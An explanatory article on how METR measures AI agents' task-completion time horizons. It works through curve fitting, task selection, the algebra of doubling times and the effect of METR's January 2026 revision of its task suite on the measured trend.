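# How task choice and curve fitting shape the measured doubling time of AI agents' time horizons

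## What a time horizon is and how a doubling time is computed

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in units of human working time. An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and use the results over many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Much of the interest since then has been in the trend, particularly the doubling time, which is the calendar time the horizon takes to double as developers release new models.

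Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To compute a doubling time, researchers choose a set of tasks, time people doing them, have agents attempt each task several times, and use a program to score every attempt as a pass or a fail. They then fit a curve to each agent's results, read a horizon off the curve, and draw a line through the horizons of successive models. The doubling time therefore depends on the choices made at each step as well as on the agents' abilities.

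### The tasks

METR's first task suite (TH1.0, for Time Horizon 1.0) had 170 tasks in three parts, which differ mainly in how long the tasks take a person.

The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a developer's work that take a few seconds. In one, people pick the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes them about three seconds.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied another 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from about a minute to around 30 hours. One mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that uses them to convert data from one format to another.

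The remaining 7 come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, and METR rates each at eight hours. In one, the person receives a language model whose embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) are in scrambled order, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

The enlarged suite of January 2026 (TH1.1) has 228 tasks, of which 66 come from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench, according to a March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

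METR did not start with so wide a range. Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. They got a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars, and when they kept only the 2024 models it fell to about three months. To steady the trend they wanted older models in the data, but the older models could do almost nothing in HCAST. So they wrote SWAA, which brought the shortest task down from a minute to under two seconds. The average success rates show why no single part of the suite could have held both GPT-2, from 2019, and the agents of 2025:

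| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run | not run |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

GPT-2's context window is too small for METR's scaffold, so the researchers assigned it zeros on the longer tasks. SWAA separates GPT-2 from GPT-3 but barely separates GPT-4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while HCAST does the reverse. SWAA tasks are mostly 2 to 15 seconds long, and HCAST tasks are mostly longer than 4 minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so a horizon in that gap depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

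### Timing people and running agents

To set the length of most tasks, METR hires baseliners, professionals with about five years' experience on average, who work from the same instructions and with the same tools as the agents and earn a bonus for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task (the ordinary average would be two and a half). Where nobody succeeded under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the length. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every reading, which is too much for a task that lasts two seconds. Task lengths carry a good deal of error, especially for long tasks.

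In the 2025 paper, each agent then made about eight separate attempts at each task; METR now runs six. Many tasks have a right answer, but others are scored on a continuous scale, such as the speed of a program, and for those METR sets a passing threshold at human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Any score below the threshold counts as a failure, however close it is.

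When Kwa and colleagues gave credit for partial scores, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, compared with 59 minutes under pass-or-fail scoring. They kept pass-or-fail scoring because, on most tasks, an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level work half the time. That seems right, though pass-or-fail scores don't show progress on the hardest tasks until an agent crosses the threshold for passing.

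### The success curve

Each agent now has a success rate on each task, and each task has a length. The success curve is the fitted relation between the two:

p = σ( b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task length, and h and b are two numbers fitted for each agent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

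The other number, b, is the slope. It is easiest to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds fall by b. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. For an agent with a 60-minute horizon and that slope, the curve gives these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
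|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon in the second row follows from the formula. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. Halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real agents, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

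Slopes in METR's publications are not all directly comparable, because they use different logarithm bases. The figure of roughly 0.6 is the average slope on the original suite in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In that paper, a slope of 0.25 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of 1.28 per doubling of task length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, the slope is per doubling, with logarithms to base 2. METR's March 2026 note computes the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is correct only if β goes with natural logarithms. Multiplying such a β by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the slope per doubling. Putting 0.6 into the March formula without converting it gives an 80% horizon of 6 minutes for the agent above, half the true value.

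The form of the curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. In that theory, the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions are estimated together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead fixes the difficulty beforehand, by assuming that it equals the logarithm of the time a person needs. This lets METR express an agent's ability in minutes or hours instead of on an abstract scale, and one agent's horizon does not depend on which other agents were tested. The assumption works well on average. Kwa and colleagues got an R² of about 0.83 when they regressed the models' mean success rate on the logarithm of human time. But tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for agents, and anything that makes long tasks unusually easy or hard for agents changes the measured horizon.

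METR fits the curve by choosing the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The fit uses all the tasks, including those far from the horizon. Because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, it cannot fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Other curves behave differently, but METR has used this one throughout.

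HCAST and SWAA tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of increasing size, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of sixteen, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the family has a total weight of four. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would give the family a total weight of sixteen, and weighting all families equally, which would give it a total weight of one. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend changed little under other weightings.

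The error bars come from a bootstrap. METR draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. The intervals are wide. On TH1.1, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes in January, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval reflects how much the horizon might change with a different sample of similar tasks, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

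All the agents face the same tasks, so a batch that happens to be easy raises every horizon together and distorts the growth from one model to the next less than it distorts the individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step uses only frontier models, those whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model when they came out. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and the doubling time is the number of days the fitted horizon takes to double.

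Two models' time horizons and release dates are enough to compute a doubling time. In its January 2026 figures, METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Anthropic released them on 24 February and 24 November 2025, according to *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81's independent re-analysis of METR's data. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 320/60 = 5.33 in 273 days. That is 2.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 5.33), or one every 113 days.

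A doubling time computed from only two points is fragile. These horizons also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting error that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by varying amounts. METR says the correction lowered horizons by up to 20%. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the rise would be 2.1 doublings and the doubling time 130 days, even though neither agent's performance had changed.

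A regression over many models and several years gives a steadier estimate. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to about a dozen frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. This is the headline figure of "about seven months", equivalent to growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. An exponential curve fits the points closely (R² of at least 0.96, depending on the details), while linear and hyperbolic curves fit badly. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. A later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days.

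The models of 2024 and early 2025 sat above the trend line, which could mean that progress had sped up, but there were too few of them to tell that from noise. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, still gives a doubling time of seven months, with the caveat that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. Extrapolating the trend in the original paper gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Over a span like that, a change in the doubling time matters far more than a constant error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A simple extrapolation from o1 would put the one-month mark 0.6 years too early if every horizon were too high by a factor of two, and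 4.8 years too early if the doubling time were twice as long.

### What a horizon does not mean

An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent could run for a whole day and have a horizon of ten minutes. A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

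A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't be assumed to do a day's work in any particular job. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. The tasks also have unusually complete instructions and a score that a program can compute, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. Finally, the baseliners start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a task that takes them two hours might take someone who already knows the project only a fraction of that.

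The 50% in a time horizon means something between having an even chance on every task of that length and being able to do half of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if an agent fails such a task once, it will often fail on a second try too.

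Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, discussed these and other misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. He thinks many people overstate the precision of the numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He therefore sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

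He also warned against treating the horizon as the length of task one can safely hand over to an agent. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the suite cannot measure horizons at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

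Kwa still stands by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, because the data cover an enormous range. In his view, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The arithmetic mostly supports him. Going from three seconds to one hour takes 10.2 doublings, and going from half a second takes 12.8. Over the six years between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that makes a doubling time of about 215 days in the first case and 170 in the second. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth, and by less in a regression, where the other models also constrain the line.

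The same argument is much weaker over a short period. Kwa estimates that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. Between February and November 2025, the measured horizon rose by a factor of only 2.4.

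## How the choice of tasks enters the doubling time: the algebra

A measurement error changes a doubling time only if it affects short and long tasks differently. Doubling times are calculated from ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number cancels out.

### Errors that are the same at every length

Three hypothetical models, released seven months apart, have horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes. If the baseliners had all worked at half the speed, every task length would double and the horizons would be 20, 40 and 80 minutes. The agents would have passed and failed the same tasks, and the horizon would still double every seven months. On a base-2 logarithmic plot, multiplying every task length by k adds log₂ k to every point, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

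Some large disagreements about the length of time horizons therefore don't affect the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in one of METR's code repositories as the people who maintain it. If the ratio were ten at every task length, horizons measured in maintainers' time would be a tenth as long as those measured in contractors' time, but the doubling time would be the same. Agents would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, which is nearly two years if each doubling takes seven months.

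The same algebra applies to the choice between 50% and 80% horizons. If all agents' success curves have the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. If newer agents had steadily steeper curves, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured nearly equal doubling times for the two, so the slopes probably had no strong trend over those years.

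### Errors that grow with length

Now suppose the recorded length of a task is related to its true length by a power law:

recorded = k × true^c

Taking logarithms gives log₂ recorded = log₂ k + c × log₂ true. Each true doubling of the horizon counts as c recorded doublings, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by c. For illustration, if c were 1.2, a true doubling time of seven months would be measured as about 5.8 months, and if c were 0.8, as 8.75 months.

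A c of 1.2 implies a large error in the recorded times of long tasks. If the recorded time is right for a one-minute task, an eight-hour task is recorded as taking 27.5 hours, which is 3.4 times too long. This shortens the measured doubling time by only a sixth, because the error builds up over almost nine doublings of task length. The same 3.4-fold error would distort the doubling time more if it built up over a shorter range of task lengths. Between 30 minutes and 8 hours, which is only four doublings, c would be about 1.45, and a true doubling time of seven months would be measured as 4.8 months.

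Such a distortion cannot be detected from the agents' results. If a success curve with slope b fits the true lengths, a curve with slope b/c fits the recorded lengths equally well, because it gives every task the same chance of success. The only remedy is to time people on the tasks again.

Kwa and colleagues think something like this happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes whose lengths were estimated by annotators. The annotators underestimated easy tasks far more than hard ones, and the horizon appeared to double in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the opposite error on METR's suite, where rating long tasks too short would make the measured doubling time too long.

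### Difficulty and the conversion curve

The choice of tasks can change the doubling time even when task lengths are measured perfectly. An agent's results depend on how hard the tasks are for agents, and human time is only a guide to that. The conversion curve, f, maps log₂ of task length to how hard the suite's tasks of that length typically are for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) builds its re-analysis of METR's data around this function.

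Put ability and difficulty on the same scale, so that an agent has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a. The 50% horizon h is then the task length at which

f(log₂ h) = a

If ability grows by r units a year, f(log₂ h) has to grow by r units a year as well. Where the conversion curve is steep, a small increase in log₂ h achieves this, and where it is flat, it takes a large one. One doubling of the horizon adds 1 to log₂ h, so

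local doubling time = (steepness of f at the current horizon) / r

Suppose the agents' ability grows by three units a year. If difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of task length, the horizon doubles every four months. If difficulty rises by a quarter of a unit instead, the horizon doubles every month, even though ability grows at the same rate.

The table shows how a flat stretch in the conversion curve affects an invented series of models whose ability rises by one unit every four months. The straight curve has a steepness of 1 throughout. The bent curve has a steepness of 0.25 between 4 and 64 minutes and 1 everywhere else.

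| Month | Ability | Horizon with a straight curve | Horizon with a bent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 4 | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 3 | 8 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 16 | 4 | 16 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | 32 minutes | 256 minutes |

With the bent curve, the horizon jumps sixteenfold between months 8 and 12, then goes back to doubling every four months. A least-squares line through all six horizons gives a doubling time of 2.3 months, but the horizon never grows at that rate. The jump happens only once, so its effect on the fitted line would shrink as the series grew longer.

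A suite can have a flat stretch even when its designer has timed every task correctly. Suppose its four-minute tasks mostly involve reading charts, which the agents do badly, and its one-hour tasks mostly involve routine code, which they do well. The one-hour tasks are then barely harder for the agents than the four-minute ones. A second designer, who tests the same agents and also times the tasks correctly, gets a steep stretch in the same place by using mostly routine code at four minutes and mostly charts at an hour.

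Adding more tasks of the same mix at some length leaves the conversion curve unchanged. If the fitted curve can follow the conversion curve's bends, the extra tasks only make the estimate at that length more precise. METR's success curve can't follow them, because it assumes a straight conversion curve. It would smooth out much of the leap in the table, and its horizons would depend partly on how many tasks the suite had at each length.

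METR's suite shows signs of bends. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the suite switches from SWAA's single-step tasks to HCAST's longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted conversion curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.

The doubling time stays constant only if the steepness of the conversion curve f stays in proportion to the growth rate of ability. The simplest case is steady growth in ability and a straight f. A bend in f could also cancel a bend in the growth of ability, but there is no particular reason why it should.

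f is unknown beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why new, longer tasks should continue the nearly straight relation found so far. If f became steeper, the horizon would grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate. If f levelled off, the horizon would become infinite at a finite date. For example, if no task had a difficulty above 10, and an agent's ability started at 7 and grew by three units a year, then after one year the agent would have at least a 50% chance of success on tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI would also have an infinite horizon if it could complete every task human experts can, at the required success rate. If developers ever build such an AI, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

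### Horizons as chains of steps

Why should difficulty rise with the logarithm of task length at all? One possible answer treats a task as a chain of steps, each of which can go wrong. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

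The approximation holds for small e. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with an even chance:

| Chance that a step fails | Step accuracy | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 96% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 98% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 steps |

The last doubling in the table requires an accuracy gain of only half a percentage point. The horizon can grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

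Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude from this that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Accuracy on a single step approaches 100% in ever smaller gains, while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling. They add that if a model's economic value depends on the length of task it can complete, further spending on computing power may pay off even when scores on short benchmarks have nearly stopped rising.

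That is correct as algebra, but diminishing gains in accuracy produce exponential growth in the horizon only if the error rate halves at regular intervals. If the error rate fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since some starting date, the gains would also diminish, but the horizon would grow only linearly. The formula shows that the horizon rises exponentially if errors fall exponentially, but it doesn't explain why errors should fall that way.

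*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains the exponential rise in horizons by growth in the computing power used in training. Error typically falls as a power of training compute, and developers have increased compute exponentially, so error falls exponentially over time and horizons rise exponentially.

Growth in training compute alone doesn't easily explain errors halving every seven months, however. On the standard estimates that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, or 6.5 doublings. Compute would therefore have to double about once a month, whereas Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time of training compute at 6 to 10 months. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but they would have to reduce it a great deal to close that gap. But the factor of 90 comes from models' errors in predicting text, and an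 agent's errors during a task may fall much faster, particularly if developers train it on such tasks.

The number of steps also has to be converted into human time. If this number is proportional to human time, the horizon in minutes doubles whenever the error rate halves. If it grew only with the square root of human time, each halving of the error rate would quadruple the horizon in minutes, and the doubling time would be half as long.

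Real agents violate both simplifying assumptions, that errors are independent and equally likely at every step and that none can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the first assumption. They gave language models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

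Accuracy fell over successive turns, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped, in larger models too. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

This affects the doubling time. If the chance of an error grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, halving the error rate lengthens the horizon by a factor of only about 1.4, so the error rate has to halve twice for the horizon to double. An agent that stops being misled by its own errors also gets a longer horizon, even if its accuracy on the first step stays the same.

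The second assumption fails because agents can notice and repair mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. In the formula, e must therefore mean the chance of an error that the agent never repairs. An agent that learns to repair half of the mistakes it used to leave unrepaired doubles its horizon, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

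If the chance of failure per step were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for real agents it is only about a fifth. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in how error-prone they are. Even with this variation, halving the error rate on every task still doubles the horizon, whatever the mix of tasks.

### Whether the exponential is an artefact of the unit

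One might object that the exponential trend is only an artefact of the unit, since a bounded error rate and an unbounded horizon can describe the same agents. Any steadily rising series becomes exponential on a suitably chosen scale. For example, if a score rises by one point a year, 2 to the power of the score doubles every year.

The strong form of the objection holds only if METR's procedure would produce exponential growth whatever the agents did, or if METR chose its scale after seeing their results. Neither seems to be the case. METR bases its task lengths on human completion times, and its researchers wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing any agent attempt them. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons, so Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". If agents had stopped improving in 2022, the horizon would have stopped growing, whether measured in seconds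 or hours.

It is much harder to dismiss a weaker form of the objection, that the doubling time depends on both the agents and the task suite, so another set of accurately timed tasks could give a different one. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that benchmark designers stretch some parts of their scale and compress others when they choose tasks. The post expresses less concern about METR's horizon because it estimates a real-world quantity. An hour does mean the same thing on any suite, but the designer still decides which one-hour tasks to include, and the conversion curve depends on that choice.

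The exponential also doesn't show that each doubling is an equal amount of progress. That claim needs an ability scale with equal intervals, and the intervals on the usual scale depend on assuming a logistic curve. Under that curve, going from a 50% to a 73% chance of success on a task counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. A different curve would space the same agents differently, and steady growth in ability might no longer look steady. The 50% horizon doesn't depend on this spacing, because stretching the ability and difficulty scales together doesn't change the task length at which the two are equal.

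None of this changes the agents' results on a fixed set of tasks, including their success rates at a given length. These rates can give a very different impression of the same progress. For example, if an invented agent has a slope of 0.6 and its horizon doubles four times, from one hour to 16 hours, its chance of success on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 65%, 77%, 86% and then 92%. The last doubling adds only six percentage points.

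Fogelson and colleagues say that which of the two measures is right depends on what the user values. They describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants the work done in that interval to be right as often as possible. As success rates approach 100%, this engineer gains less and less from each new model, and cheap models eventually become almost as useful as the most expensive ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at a tolerable error rate, and for that engineer the advantage of the best models keeps growing.

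## Measuring the same models on a revised task suite

Two suites of accurately timed tasks can give different doubling times for the same models, but algebra can't show how large the difference is likely to be. The nearest thing to an experiment on this is METR's January 2026 revision, which replaced the TH1.0 suite with TH1.1. METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models, so those models have time horizons on both suites.

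### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of the updates, 27 changed the task's definition, 13 changed its recorded human time, and 13 changed both. The 102 unchanged tasks make up less than half of the new suite. SWAA still has 66 tasks, and if METR updated none of those, only 36 of the other 162 tasks are the same as before.

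METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks. They are HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper and have since passed METR's quality checks. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, had faulty scoring, or were easy for agents to pass without doing the work.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars for the best models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1.0 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the larger suite was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026).

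The revision does not isolate the effect of task choice, because METR also changed the software that runs the agents and measured fewer models. The omitted models were no longer available, would have needed a different scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. The trend is based on 17 frontier models in TH1.0 and 11 in TH1.1.

### Doubling times on the two suites

METR gives doubling times for three periods, all from before the March 2026 fitting correction. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR reports them.

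| Models in the trend | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the two trends share their three oldest points, which cover the first three years. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their TH1.0 horizons with the new horizons of later models.

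METR measured every model from 2023 onwards separately on the old and new suites. The doubling time for these models is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, which is 21% shorter. On the new suite, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year instead of 2.2, or 26% more often, and grows by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, which is 19% shorter.

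*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, says the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI was that METR's estimates of progress had become much faster. Most of the drop from the old headline doubling time of seven months to the new 89 days comes from measuring a different period. On the old suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days. The revised suite shortens it by another 20 days, to 89.

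### Which models moved

METR lists seven models with horizons on both suites:

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

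Older models' measured horizons fell on TH1.1 and newer models' rose, so the trend line became steeper. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (labelled 1106). Between these two models, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 138 minutes on TH1.0, which is 4.0 doublings, or one every 159 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days.

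On the revised task suite, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The change to GPT-4's horizon shortened the doubling time more because it was larger in proportion, at 1.2 doublings compared with 0.6. If METR had changed only GPT-4's horizon, the doubling time between the two models would have been 122 days, compared with 138 days if it had changed only GPT-5's.

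The same pattern appears in a trend line, and it doesn't depend on which models METR left out. Six of the seven models in the table were frontier models (Claude Opus 4 was behind o3). A least-squares line through those six gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1.0 and 137 on TH1.1, a fall of 20%. Replacing only the two GPT-4 horizons with their TH1.1 values lowers the 172 days to 145, while replacing only those of the four 2025 models lowers it to 161.

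So the revised estimate of how fast agents improved up to the end of 2025 depends heavily on how well two models from 2023 did on tasks of a few minutes. Horizons of this length are hard to measure. They fall in the gap between SWAA's tasks and most of HCAST's, where the fit has little data. They also lie at the start of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the conversion curve, where a small change in task difficulty can change a horizon a lot. That may be why GPT-4's horizon more than halved.

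GPT-4 also explains why the trend since 2019 did not change. Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes the trend since 2023 steeper because GPT-4 is at the start of that series. It is near the middle of the series that starts in 2019, so lowering its horizon mostly makes the data less linear rather than changing the slope. METR did find a slightly worse linear fit for the stitched trend. The horizon also rose by about 12.5 doublings over the whole period, and the 11% rise in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon adds only 0.15 doublings to that.

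METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so show a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite enough of an improvement to accept a change in the quantity being estimated. If the two suites estimate different quantities, more data won't make their doubling times agree, and which one is right depends on what the tasks are supposed to represent. METR similarly concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks on which it wants to measure performance.

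### New tasks or new software

Until 2026, METR ran its agents on Vivaria, a system it built in 2023. With TH1.1, it switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The two systems give the model slightly different prompts and tools, so the switch could have changed the measured horizons even if the tasks had stayed the same.

To separate the two effects, METR ran three models on both suites under both systems. The last row of the table gives the doubling time between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 338 days apart.

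| | TH1.0 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

Both changes shorten this doubling time, but the new tasks shorten it more. They account for 17 to 22 days of the 27-day fall, and the new software accounts for the other 5 to 10, depending on which change is made first. METR also concludes that the software contributed relatively little to the changes.

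The choice between Vivaria and Inspect did matter for some models, though. METR compared scores task by task on the old suite, for these three models and two later ones, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon under Inspect (164 minutes) than under Vivaria (122 minutes). The differences between individual tasks did not look systematic.

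The older of the two GPT-4 versions gives a cleaner test of the new tasks' effect, because METR measured it on them with the old software, shortly before the model was withdrawn. Its time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes because of the change in tasks and some random variation between runs, not because of the switch to Inspect.

### What the error bars cover

METR points out that the new doubling time of 131 days since 2023 lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. However, it is only 2 days above the lower bound, and the old estimate of 165 days lies outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

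Whether the change could be due to chance depends on what these intervals measure. The bootstrap resamples the suite's roughly 80 task families, so the intervals estimate how much the results would vary if METR replaced its tasks with a new set of the same general kind.

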